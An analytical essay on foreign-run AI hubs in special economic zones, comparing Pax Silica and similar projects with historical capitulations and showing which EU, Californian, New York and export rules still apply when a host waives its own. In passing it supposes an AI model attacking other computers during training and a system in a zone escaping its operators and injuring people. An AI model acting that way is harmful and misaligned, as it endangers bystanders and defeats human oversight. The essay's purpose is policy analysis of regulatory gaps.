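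The World Socialist Web Site's *Washington’s Pax Silica and the return of extraterritoriality in the Philippines* makes the most direct comparison with the old treaties. It likens the American request to the 1844 Treaty of Wangxia, which gave the United States, without fighting, the privileges in China that Britain had won by war. It also points to Shanghai's International Settlement, where a foreign council ran its own police, courts and prison on Chinese territory. The article accepts that the Philippine government formally rejected the request, but argues that the question stays open until the two governments sign the operating terms.

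That last point is sound, but other parts of the argument are weaker. The article treats embassies as American soil, which they are not. It also claims that American servicemen accused of crimes in the Philippines face American military tribunals if they face trial at all. Yet Philippine courts convicted the two marines it names, Daniel Smith and Joseph Scott Pemberton, and the dispute was over who held them afterwards. Those cases are still a useful precedent, arguably a better one than Shanghai, because the same two governments divided authority over Americans on Philippine soil, with the Philippines keeping the right to try them but giving up part of their custody.

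Other critics are concerned about economic sovereignty. In *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026), the environmental group CEC Philippines asks who will control the supply chains, who will benefit and who will bear the costs. It warns that the Philippines could remain a supplier of land, minerals and water while foreign companies capture most of the value. Applying Philippine law in full would answer the fear of a new treaty port but do little to address this complaint. The two concerns are easy to confuse, especially because the site is near the former American air base at Clark. Analysts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026) said the hub marked a symbolic American return.

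Officials see the project as a normal business deal. Bingcang notes that BCDA has already worked with Japan on the city's master plan, with a Singaporean state-owned company on Clark's airport and with South Korea on water supply. He says the Philippines lacks the capital and technology but has land, workers and a good location. Helberg, quoted by the academic Heydarian, told an online critic that "everyone wins from a secure supply chain".

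Munoz makes a more detailed case for an ordinary zone, arguing that the United States can get the security it wants under existing Philippine law. BCDA can build and run utilities, and he says it could write American-vetted cybersecurity procedures into them. He suggests following Singapore's Jurong Island and Dubai's Jebel Ali, which attracted foreign capital with separate, well-protected infrastructure. He adds that Bingcang, by ruling out immunity, kept the project within existing law, so Congress did not need to act.

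His proposal deals well with physical security and hacking. It does less to address Helberg's worry about a change of government, since a later Philippine congress could amend the laws that created the zone. An investor who wants protection from that needs a promise that the host cannot easily withdraw. The two governments still seem to disagree about such a promise, and a harmless-looking clause that provides one could restrict what a future AI regulator can do.

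### How much of the hub is data centres?

The Philippine zone may have no data centres. Marcos said on 20 November that the project would not include any, although Bingcang had said in April that BCDA was discussing data centre investments with American firms. In July BusinessWorld listed the planned uses as facilities for AI, mineral processing, semiconductors and advanced manufacturing. Helberg told the Journal that the factories would be highly automated and run around the clock.

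The site's expected power demand casts some doubt on what Marcos said. Munoz puts it at 5,000 megawatts, which is more than a third of current peak demand on Luzon, the country's main island, and equals the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. Munoz cites AI data centres as well as chip packaging as reasons for the demand. But mineral processing and chip-making also use a lot of electricity, so the figure does not show that Marcos was wrong.

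If his statement holds, rules on training or hosting large AI models would apply to little at New Clark City. Rules on using AI would still matter, because a factory run by autonomous machines can have serious accidents, and the Philippine authorities would need to hear about them.

### Fort Foundry One

Israel had considered a similar project three months before the Philippine agreement. A non-binding memorandum of January 2026 sets out plans for Fort Foundry One, a 4,000-acre site the same size as the Philippine hub. The site would have a 99-year lease, and permits would be issued within 120 days. Israel would keep sovereignty, while Americans would manage the site from day to day.

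On paper, this arrangement is milder than the one Washington requested in the Philippines, because Israel retains sovereignty and there is no provision for American common law. The practical effect would depend on how the permits and management worked. For example, an Israeli agency might have to approve an AI system that controlled dangerous machinery. If the permit were granted automatically after 120 days, an agency short of specialists could lose the chance to decide. The deadline would only make officials work faster if they could still refuse the permit or attach conditions.

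Day-to-day management raises a smaller version of the problem with Estonia's servers in Luxembourg, where Luxembourg's law applies but its officials cannot freely enter. An American manager would control the gate and keep the site's records. Israeli inspectors might have the legal right to enter but still depend on that manager to learn that something had gone wrong.

The project seems to have moved slowly at first. In April BCDA described the Philippine site as the first of its kind to be established under Pax Silica, which suggests that Fort Foundry One was still a plan then. In the chip industry, a "foundry" is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies, so the name suggests manufacturing rather than data centres, though a name is weak evidence.

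### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced their AI campus in May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. They planned 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity on a site of ten square miles. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus, and American companies would operate data centres there. The first large project, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and its partners.

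The governments did not announce any immunity or transfer of jurisdiction. Without either, Emirati law governs the land, the buildings and the people who work there, although the companies can choose another law for disputes under their contracts with each other. An Emirati rule requiring operators to report AI accidents would apply on the campus too.

American law applies to the campus through its chips. Exporting the most advanced American AI chips to the Emirates requires a licence from the US Commerce Department, which can set conditions on who uses them and how the operator guards them. When the department approved a shipment for G42 in November 2025, it required the company to meet security and reporting standards. The Emirates also promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, chiefly to stop the technology from reaching other countries.

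This is close to the reverse of a capitulation, because a company running American chips in Abu Dhabi must satisfy both the Emirati authorities and the US Commerce Department. The American conditions are mainly meant to keep chips and computing power out of the wrong hands, so they do not create a system for reporting AI accidents, but they leave the Emirates free to create one. Because the United States can refuse to license the next shipment of chips, it also has considerable power over the campus without any exemption from local law.

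## Which AI safety and reporting rules a zone could switch off

Today's AI rules depend on one or more of four things: where the data centre is, where the company sells the model, who developed the model and whose chips it runs on. A zone can switch off only rules that depend on the data centre's location. American chip licences, for example, apply in Abu Dhabi because the chips are American, so the Emirates could not remove them through a zone agreement.

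### Rules tied to the site

The authorities in charge of a data centre's site issue its permits for land, power and water, and carry out fire and labour inspections. A zone agreement can transfer this work to a special agency, change the rules or drop them.

Governments sometimes also require companies to keep data on machines inside the country. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, lists enforcement and auditing among the reasons, along with privacy, cybersecurity and economic security. Some trade agreements, Maciel adds, aim to limit governments' power to restrict data flows. A host country that has signed one may therefore have given up some control over data before anyone proposes a zone.

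Which privacy laws apply depends only partly on where the data centre is. The EU's data protection law also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Europe. A zone could therefore exempt a data centre from the host country's privacy law but not from the EU's.

For AI safety, the most useful rule of this kind would be a duty to report large computing clusters. The United States briefly had one under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told companies to report the location and total power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU makes most large data centres report their energy and water use, but not what they train. A host that wanted to know about big training runs in its territory would therefore need its own rule. A zone agreement could remove that rule, and none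 of the foreign laws described below would require anyone to tell the host.

### Europe regulates the sale

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act applies the Act to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever those companies are. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The European Commission repeats in its published answers that these rules bind providers from outside the EU. The rules apply wherever the provider trained the model.

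Every provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The provider must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, which could include a data centre in a foreign zone.

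The timing is less favourable to regulators. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, apart from tests in real-world conditions. One duty can start earlier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, and companies can know this before training ends, according to the Act's preamble. A developer may therefore have to report a model while still training it in the zone, but only if it plans to sell in Europe.

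Customers who adapt a model rarely take over these duties. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission presumes a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 3 × 10^26 operations, a customer would have to use more than 10^26 operations to modify the model. Almost nobody does that, so responsibility would normally stay with the company that trained the model in the zone.

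The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine the models' providers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to delay duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. Under the amended Article 2, selling a general-purpose model still triggers its provider's duties. The article also still exempts AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could matter in a zone that a government justifies on security grounds.

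### California regulates whoever trained the model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", defined as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not mention California or any other place of training or sale.

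Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They have to:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and update it at least once a year;
- publish the results of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months.

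All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, a small sum for a company of that size.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Its duties apply to the developer, much as a Dutch consul's authority applied to Dutch merchants in Aleppo, but California did not ask any host for permission and did not displace the host's own law. A zone agreement could not cancel these duties. A company might try to avoid them by having a foreign subsidiary do the training, but the words "initiated the training" probably still cover a parent company that ordered the work.

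An exception at the end of SB 53 could matter more to a zone. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a frontier developer and a federal government body. At New Clark City, the United States would be the main tenant and could sublet to American companies. If a sublease prohibited a developer from disclosing accidents at the site to anyone except federal officials, the developer could argue that it no longer had to report them to California. No public document suggests that the US government has proposed such a term, but adding one would not require a concession from the Philippines.

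### New York adds a place

New York's RAISE Act covers similar developers, but only for models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A model trained abroad would still fall under the Act if New Yorkers used it, or perhaps if a team in Manhattan wrote some of the training code.

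MultiState suggests that this limit could help the law survive a legal challenge. American courts read the Constitution's commerce clause as restricting states' power to burden trade beyond their borders, a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause. California's broader wording is more exposed to that challenge, especially when applied to a developer with few ties to the state. A narrower law may therefore be easier to enforce.

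New York's duties resemble California's. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* lists confidential quarterly summaries of internal catastrophic-risk assessments, and reports within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a set of negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the earlier version. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody has to file a report under it yet.

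### The threat of a federal override

Both state laws could disappear, or lose much of their force, even without a zone. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws through the courts. The Department of Justice set up a team to do this in a memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the department joined the AI company xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

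An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, as the law firm Manatt notes in its analysis *The Coming AI Preemption War*. The analysis calls the administration's constitutional arguments fragile or untested. It names SB 53 as a likely target, on the theory that such laws force companies to speak.

Congress does have that power, and members of both parties have been drafting bills. In June, a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with Trahan among the cosponsors, would set national rules on independent audits, incident reports and catastrophic-risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In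 September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

None of these had become law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the mixture of state laws to continue, though they think a federal standard is possible.

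For a zone abroad, what the federal law required would matter more than its override of state rules. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a duty on American companies to report accidents wherever they trained their models, that duty would still apply in the zone. If Congress removed the state rules and put little in their place, an American developer abroad would lose its main reporting duty under American law, and the host's own rules would become more important.

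This also affects what a host gets if it accepts "American law" inside a zone, as Washington asked the Philippines to do. As of December 2026, the reporting duties for frontier models are in state law, so even a clause importing all federal law would bring in no general duty to report an AI accident.

### Chip licences and the November rule

For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on advanced chips, did not treat renting out computing power as an export, which left a large gap in the controls. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an opinion that BIS gave in 2009 and confirmed in 2014.

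Companies needed a licence to send the chips themselves to a Chinese-owned business abroad. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) confirmed that this applied to businesses with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, even if they operated elsewhere. But a Chinese company could rent time on chips that someone else owned in a third country.

A new rule that applies worldwide narrowed that opening on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

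"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 of them:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

Splitting the work between buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold, because the rule counts data centres together if they are networked into a single system. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a zone operator that imported chips for an American customer might need a licence before renting the same machines to a Chinese one. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The rule is open for public comment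 until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that buyers might pass them on. The Philippines is not on the list. The rule exempts qualifying users with American headquarters or an American parent, provided the exporter files reports. Two companies renting neighbouring halls in Malaysia could therefore face different American requirements, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

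These controls limit access to computing power and do not test whether a model is safe. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An American developer could train a dangerous model in a zone without breaking the November rule, provided the site did not also supply Chinese companies.

The United States briefly planned to require licences to export the weights of some advanced models, under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are needed to run a copy of it. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule formally removed the control on weights. Washington could still attach safety reporting to a chip licence, much as it attached security and reporting standards to G42's licence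 for the Emirates. That would give a zone a duty that the host could neither waive nor control.

### One model, trained in a zone

A hypothetical American developer has its headquarters in San Francisco and annual revenue of $5 billion. It trains a model in a foreign zone using 3 × 10^26 operations, then sells it in Europe and California. The zone agreement exempts the site from the host country's laws on AI and on inspecting computing facilities.

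The exemption switches off the host's reporting and inspection rules, but no other government loses a power. The European duties still apply because the company sells the model in Europe. All of SB 53's duties for large developers apply too, since the company has trained a frontier model and earns far more than $500 million. New York's law will apply from January if New Yorkers can use the model or the company does some of the work in New York. Any chip licence the company needed still binds it.

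If the company keeps the model for its own use, perhaps to write software and run research, most of the European duties for the model do not apply because the company has not placed it on the market. However, the Act's preamble treats purely internal models as outside the market only if they are not essential to a product or service for others, so a model that helped to run the company's European product might still count as being on the market. The Act's separate rules for AI systems can also apply if someone uses a system's output in the EU.

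California's law fits this case much better. The company does not have to publish a release report, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. But it still has to publish its risk plan, send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments and report incidents. New York's law also covers internal use if there is a link to New York.

In another version, the company sells the model, but only outside Europe and California. The European duties again do not apply unless the model enters the EU through another company's product. In that case, the original developer can count as the provider under the Commission's guidelines unless it clearly excluded the European market. SB 53 still applies in full because the company's headquarters are in San Francisco and the law does not depend on Californian customers.

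If the company instead had its headquarters in Texas, with no staff or customers in California, SB 53 as written would still cover it, but California's attorney general would have trouble enforcing it. A Californian court can hear the case only if the company has some connection to the state, and the commerce clause objection would be strong.

| Rules | Sold in Europe and California | Used only inside the company | Sold in neither market |
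|---|---|---|---|
| Host's AI and inspection rules | Off | Off | Off |
| EU AI Act | Applies | Mostly falls away | Falls away unless the model or its output reaches the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Applies in full | Risk plan, internal-use summaries and incident reports remain | Applies in full; hard to enforce without ties to California |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only with a link to New York | Only with a link to New York | Only with a link to New York |
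| American chip licences | Apply where required | Apply where required | Apply where required |

The gap would be biggest for a developer whose home country has no comparable law and that uses its model internally or sells it only in lightly regulated markets. If the host country had waived its own rules, the American chip controls might be the only ones left, and they would not require the developer to report an accident caused by the model.

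### Would a haven be harmless if the rules followed the product?

A supporter of AI zones could reply that the leading developers need customers in rich markets. Europe can impose its conditions on companies that want to sell there, so it should matter little where they train their models. This is a good argument about risks to customers, because a model with a poor safety record must still meet European testing duties if it was trained in Manila or Riyadh.

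It is much weaker for harm that occurs before a sale. A model might attack other computers during training, or the company might use it to run experiments that nobody outside knows about. The European exemption for research and development covers much of this period. SB 53 goes further, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations. A company halfway through a training run and still below that figure could argue that an incident does not involve a frontier model. The company would already count as a frontier developer, because that definition includes computing power it intends to use.

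California's SB 53 leaves a clearer gap on theft. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, but the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied the weights from a data centre in a zone, the developer might have nothing to report to California until someone used the copy to hurt people. A host country could require a report within hours and send police to the building, but a zone agreement could take away both powers.

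A developer could also keep its strongest model inside the zone and sell a smaller one trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Tests of the smaller model would not necessarily detect what the larger one could do. MultiState reports that New York's original bill covered distilled models but the final act left them out. California's SB 53 would still cover the larger model through its internal-use duties, so its focus on the developer works better here than a rule about the product.

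Even where a reporting duty survives, the report may not reach the government of the country where the harm occurred. If a system in a Philippine zone escaped its operators' control and injured people nearby, SB 53 would require a report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law makes those reports confidential and allows them to be shared with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is better because it requires developers to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the local police. But a developer might argue that the police were not an appropriate authority if the zone agreement had removed their jurisdiction.

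Without visiting a data centre, the EU's AI Office can ask for documents, test a model through a remote connection and fine a company that refuses. These tools are less useful for finding an undeclared training run or checking that an operator has shut down a machine. Those tasks may require someone to enter the building, and European officials cannot search a site in another country without that country's consent. The host country's own officials can normally search it, unless the zone agreement bars them.

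Today, a host government with no AI inspectors would lose little in practice by agreeing not to send any into a zone. California's SB 53, for example, relies on companies to report on themselves and creates no team of data centre inspectors, even for sites in the state. The host would lose more if governments moved from company reports to direct checks on large training runs.

### Rules that do not exist yet

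Many likely hosts have few AI safety rules so far, so what matters most for them is how an exemption applies to laws passed later. That can depend on a few words in the exemption's text.

A host might sign a zone agreement in 2027, and its parliament might pass an AI law in 2029 requiring operators of all large clusters to register them, report accidents within a day and admit inspectors. If the agreement lists the statutes that do not apply in the zone, the new law would apply because it is not on the list. If the agreement replaces the host's law in general, as the Saudi draft would for private and extended hubs, the new law would not apply. Nor would it apply if the agreement exempted the zone from "all regulation of AI", even if the host had no such regulation when it signed.

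The host may think it loses nothing by granting this exemption, because it gives up no rule that anyone currently enforces. Its negotiators can estimate the revenue lost to a ten-year tax break, but they cannot estimate the value of an inspection law that nobody has drafted. A company planning to run a data centre for decades has more reason to think about such a law, and may also ask the host to promise not to change its rules. The host can avoid some of the problem by naming the exempted laws and stating that later safety laws will apply in the zone.

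## Why hosts grant exemptions and foreign powers ask for them

Host governments give up legal powers because they expect something in return, and the early sultans gained valuable supplies and allies. The English brought metal for the sultan's guns. Ottoman officials generally cared more about keeping markets and arsenals supplied than about protecting local producers, so they welcomed foreigners who brought goods in. The sultans also made grants to useful allies. France was the great rival of the Habsburgs, whom the sultans fought in Hungary and the Mediterranean, and the Dutch Republic had fought Habsburg Spain for four decades before it got its capitulations in 1612.

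The sultan gave up little by leaving these merchants to their consuls. Christian and Jewish communities in the empire already settled many of their own family and inheritance disputes, so Ottoman officials were used to groups having their own judges. A qadi in Aleppo had nothing to gain from judging a quarrel between two Dutchmen over a debt incurred in Amsterdam.

### Were the grants harmless while the host was strong?

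Defenders of the early sultans often argue that the capitulations did no damage until the empire weakened. The argument has some merit, because a host that can end privileges and set terms for restoring them loses little by granting them. When Selim II went to war with Venice over Cyprus in 1570, the Venetian privileges lapsed and Ottoman officials detained Venetian merchants. Venice recovered its position only after it made peace in 1573 and gave up the island.

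But some of the problems appeared early. English and Dutch merchants paid 3% customs, less than the sultan's own Christian and Jewish merchants commonly paid, which gave those subjects a reason to want foreign status. Pauw's complaints about the consular court in Aleppo date from 1615, when nobody thought of the empire as weak.

The French capitulations of 1740 fit the theory less well. The empire had just fought a successful war against Austria and recovered Belgrade, and it granted the capitulations to reward France, whose ambassador, the marquis de Villeneuve, had mediated the peace. They no longer needed each new sultan's confirmation, so the sultan was giving up one of his best safeguards. The empire was less formidable in 1740 than when it took Cyprus, but France did not extract this concession by force.

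The claim is roughly right about the harm done in any one year but wrong about the documents, because a bad clause that a strong host can ignore or bargain around passes to its weaker successor. The same could happen to a rich Gulf state that signed a loose exemption for an AI hub today, confident of getting its way in any dispute.

### What Qing officials thought they were giving up

The Qing government signed the Treaty of Nanjing in August 1842 under threat from British warships on the Yangtze. Its reasons for accepting consular jurisdiction are less obvious, because Qing officials put up little resistance to it. Shortly after the signing, the Chinese negotiators themselves wrote to the British envoy, Henry Pottinger, suggesting that British officials deal with British merchants and Chinese officials with Chinese subjects, to prevent trouble.

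In *Grounds of Judgment*, the historian Pär Cassel explains the Qing's legal exemptions for foreigners partly by how the dynasty already governed its own subjects. The dynasty was Manchu, and most of its subjects were Han Chinese. Manchus and other members of the banners, the hereditary military households, came under separate authorities, and a county magistrate could not simply punish them as he would a Han farmer. A special official handled disputes between bannermen and Han civilians, sometimes sitting jointly with the magistrate. Mongols had their own legal code. Officials trained in this system found it natural for a group of outsiders to answer to its own headmen. On Cassel's account, the treaties built on these local precedents as well as on Western demands. The Mixed Court opened in Shanghai in 1864, with a Chinese magistrate hearing some cases alongside a foreign assessor. This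 was less unusual in China than it would have been in London, because Qing officials already held joint hearings.

Cassel's best evidence may be the treaty that the Qing signed with Japan in 1871, when they were not negotiating under military pressure. It gave each country's consuls jurisdiction over their own people in the other country, and Chinese consuls tried Chinese residents of Japan until the two countries went to war in 1894. Qing officials would hardly have asked for consular courts, or granted them to Japan, if they had regarded them as purely a humiliation.

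The convenience explanation can be taken too far, partly because the British had reasons to promote it. George Thomas Staunton, an East India Company employee in Canton, published the first English translation of the Qing penal code in 1810. *Jurisdictional Politics in Canton and the First English Translation* (2023) argues that Staunton presented the legal accommodation in Canton as a one-sided Qing concession and left out the Company's part in making the situation unstable. British and Chinese jurisdiction overlapped there long before the treaties, and both sides pressed their claims.

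The Qing emperor could change the rules for bannermen whenever he liked, but he could not change a treaty with Britain, and this difference mattered later. A modern government with hundreds of special economic zones could make the same mistake of treating a treaty exemption like a domestic one. Its officials are used to granting exemptions and withdrawing them under domestic law, so they may see a foreign power's request to exempt an AI hub as a request for one more zone.

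### What a host hopes to get now

The Philippine government wants to process its raw minerals at home instead of exporting them. Context.ph's *Philippine, US forge multi-billion AI hub deal* reports that Rodolfo, the trade undersecretary, spoke of making "green metals" and more valuable "tech metals" for AI equipment, and that at least ten companies had shown interest in fields from robotics to water management. Luxembourg more likely wanted a reputation as a safe place for other countries' data, since the fee Estonia pays is too small to have been the motive. The Emirates have money and energy but need American chips, which helps explain why they accepted extra American rules and did not have to grant exemptions from their own.

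Companies, for their part, may want speed more than immunity. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. The American version is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. They estimated how much of that value various setbacks would destroy:

| Setback for the American site | Loss |
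|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay costs so much because the site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. It can also set an AI developer back against its competitors. Small differences in speed can change which country looks best. The Emirates average about 22 months from approval to running chips, not counting delays from the war in Iran, and the United States about 24. If India cut a year from its timeline, it would rise from fifth place to second.

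A host that can approve a site quickly and connect it to power can offer developers something valuable without exempting them from its courts or safety laws. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that governments able to shorten approval times will have "significant flexibility to shape the bargains they strike" with developers. They recommend fast-track reviews for projects that meet conditions, such as clean power or tax commitments. A host could add accident reporting to these conditions.

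The paper says its figures rest on many assumptions. The setbacks it compares do not include a host government cancelling the contract, which is a serious omission for the Philippines. Manila Bulletin's editorial on the American request said that new presidents often review, renegotiate or cancel infrastructure contracts signed by their predecessors. It called the American demands excessive but the fear behind them reasonable.

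### The commitment problem

This fear is an example of what economists call a commitment problem. Before a company builds, it can choose among several countries, so a host has good reason to offer low taxes and light rules. After the company has built, it cannot move the foundations and power lines. The host can then raise taxes or add conditions, and the company will put up with them as long as staying costs less than leaving. A careful company foresees this and either stays away or asks for better terms to cover the risk.

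The host loses from this too, even if it is honest. A president who intends to keep a promise cannot prove it, and cannot commit the next president to it. The government may have to offer a larger tax break to offset the doubt, or it may lose the project. So a host can have good reason to bind itself, for example with a stability clause. Helberg described this problem accurately when he said that investments must "outlast administrations in both our countries".

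The argument for protecting investors against broken promises does not cover every case in which a state stops a project. In October 2026 Finnish authorities told Google to halt work on data centres there. *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company had cleared an estimated 250,000 trees before the environmental review was complete. Although Google had already invested, the complaint was that it had started too early under the existing rules. A zone agreement that prevented Finland from acting would have given Google much more than protection against a change of terms.

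### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how such bargains, mainly over mines and oil fields, tend to change. At the start, the foreign company has the capital and the skills, nobody knows whether the venture will make a profit, and the host offers generous terms. If the venture succeeds, the risk that justified those terms is gone. By then the company cannot easily withdraw its investment, local officials and engineers have learned the business, and voters ask why foreigners keep so much of the profit. The host then demands a new deal, a pattern Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain". Chile raised its share of the earnings of American copper companies over the post-war decades and nationalised their mines in 1971.

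Vernon's theory predicts that the host gains power over time, but under the capitulations the host lost it. The two cases differ in what the foreigners could lose and in who backed them. A European merchant in Aleppo had some stock, some money owed to him and perhaps a warehouse lease, and could leave within a season. Britain and France, meanwhile, grew far stronger than the Ottoman Empire and treated their merchants' privileges as their own treaty rights. Vernon's basic model describes a company bargaining with a government, and it works less well when a powerful home state takes the company's side.

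It also fits some industries better than others. Stephen Kobrin tested it on foreign manufacturers in developing countries in 1987 and found little sign that their bargains with host governments weakened over time, as mining companies' had. A copper mine may be able to run without its parent company after ten years, but a factory that depends on its parent for new technology cannot. An AI data centre resembles the factory, because its chips age quickly and the host cannot make new ones.

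### A $10 billion site

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a site, $6 billion of it on chips and $4 billion on buildings and power equipment. It writes off the chips evenly over five years and the buildings over twenty. During the first five years, the amount it has not yet written off after $t$ years, in billions of dollars, is:

$$E(t) = 6\left(1 - \frac{t}{5}\right) + 4\left(1 - \frac{t}{20}\right)$$

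This is a crude measure of how much the company stands to lose if the host turns on it.

| Time | Chips | Buildings | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | $6.0bn | $4.0bn | $10.0bn |
| After year 1 | $4.8bn | $3.8bn | $8.6bn |
| After year 3 | $2.4bn | $3.4bn | $5.8bn |
| After year 5, old chips | $0 | $3.0bn | $3.0bn |
| After year 5, chips just replaced | $6.0bn | $3.0bn | $9.0bn |
| After year 10, old chips | $0 | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |

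A mining company commits most of its money once, but the data centre company has to decide every five years whether to spend another $6 billion on chips, and it can spend that money in a different country. If the host announces a new tax worth $4 billion over five years just before the company orders new chips, the company would lose less by abandoning its $3 billion buildings than by paying the tax. If the host waits until the chips are running, the company has up to $9 billion at risk and will probably pay. Because the company can foresee this, it has a reason to ask for new promises before each order.

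The host's bargaining power is therefore greatest just after equipment is installed and lowest just before the next installation. Each replacement reopens the original negotiation, and the host has more to lose than before. By then thousands of people may work at the site and the local budget may depend on it, so exemptions could accumulate even without foreign military pressure or imperial decline. The cycle could also help the host if each exemption expired with its generation of chips, because the company would then have to ask for it again and the host could refuse.

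The table overstates the company's exposure in one way, because the company could ship its chips elsewhere or sell them, subject to any export licence. If the chips kept most of their value, the loss from leaving would be closer to the value of the buildings. But accounting values don't include the income the company would lose while it moved.

Even if these figures are right, they justify much less protection than investors might request. Most of the money needs about five years of security, while a 99-year lease, of the kind under discussion at New Clark City, would last for about twenty generations of chips. The commitment problem also gives no reason to waive accident reporting, which costs almost nothing compared with a $10 billion investment. Investors have a stronger case for protection against a regulator's power to shut down a site. At the revenue in the Carnegie model, closing a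 100-megawatt data centre for a month would cost nearly $200 million, so an investor could reasonably ask who may order a closure, on what evidence, and how quickly a court would review it. These concerns justify clear limits on the power, which a host could set without giving up the power itself.

### Who wanted the privileges on the foreign side

Merchants and the diplomats they paid, rather than European governments, sometimes led the campaign for privileges. For about two centuries the Levant Company, which held the English monopoly on trade with the Ottoman Empire, paid the salary of the English ambassador in Istanbul. Consuls earned most of their income from fees on their own merchants' cargoes. The ambassador and consuls therefore had strong reasons to press for lower duties and wider jurisdiction, and to treat any loss of privileges as a dangerous precedent.

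When a home government tried to be more accommodating, its merchants could stop it. In 1869 Rutherford Alcock, the British minister in Beijing, negotiated a revision of the treaties that would have let China raise some duties and open a consulate in Hong Kong. British merchants campaigned against it, and the British government refused to ratify it the following year, so China got neither concession.

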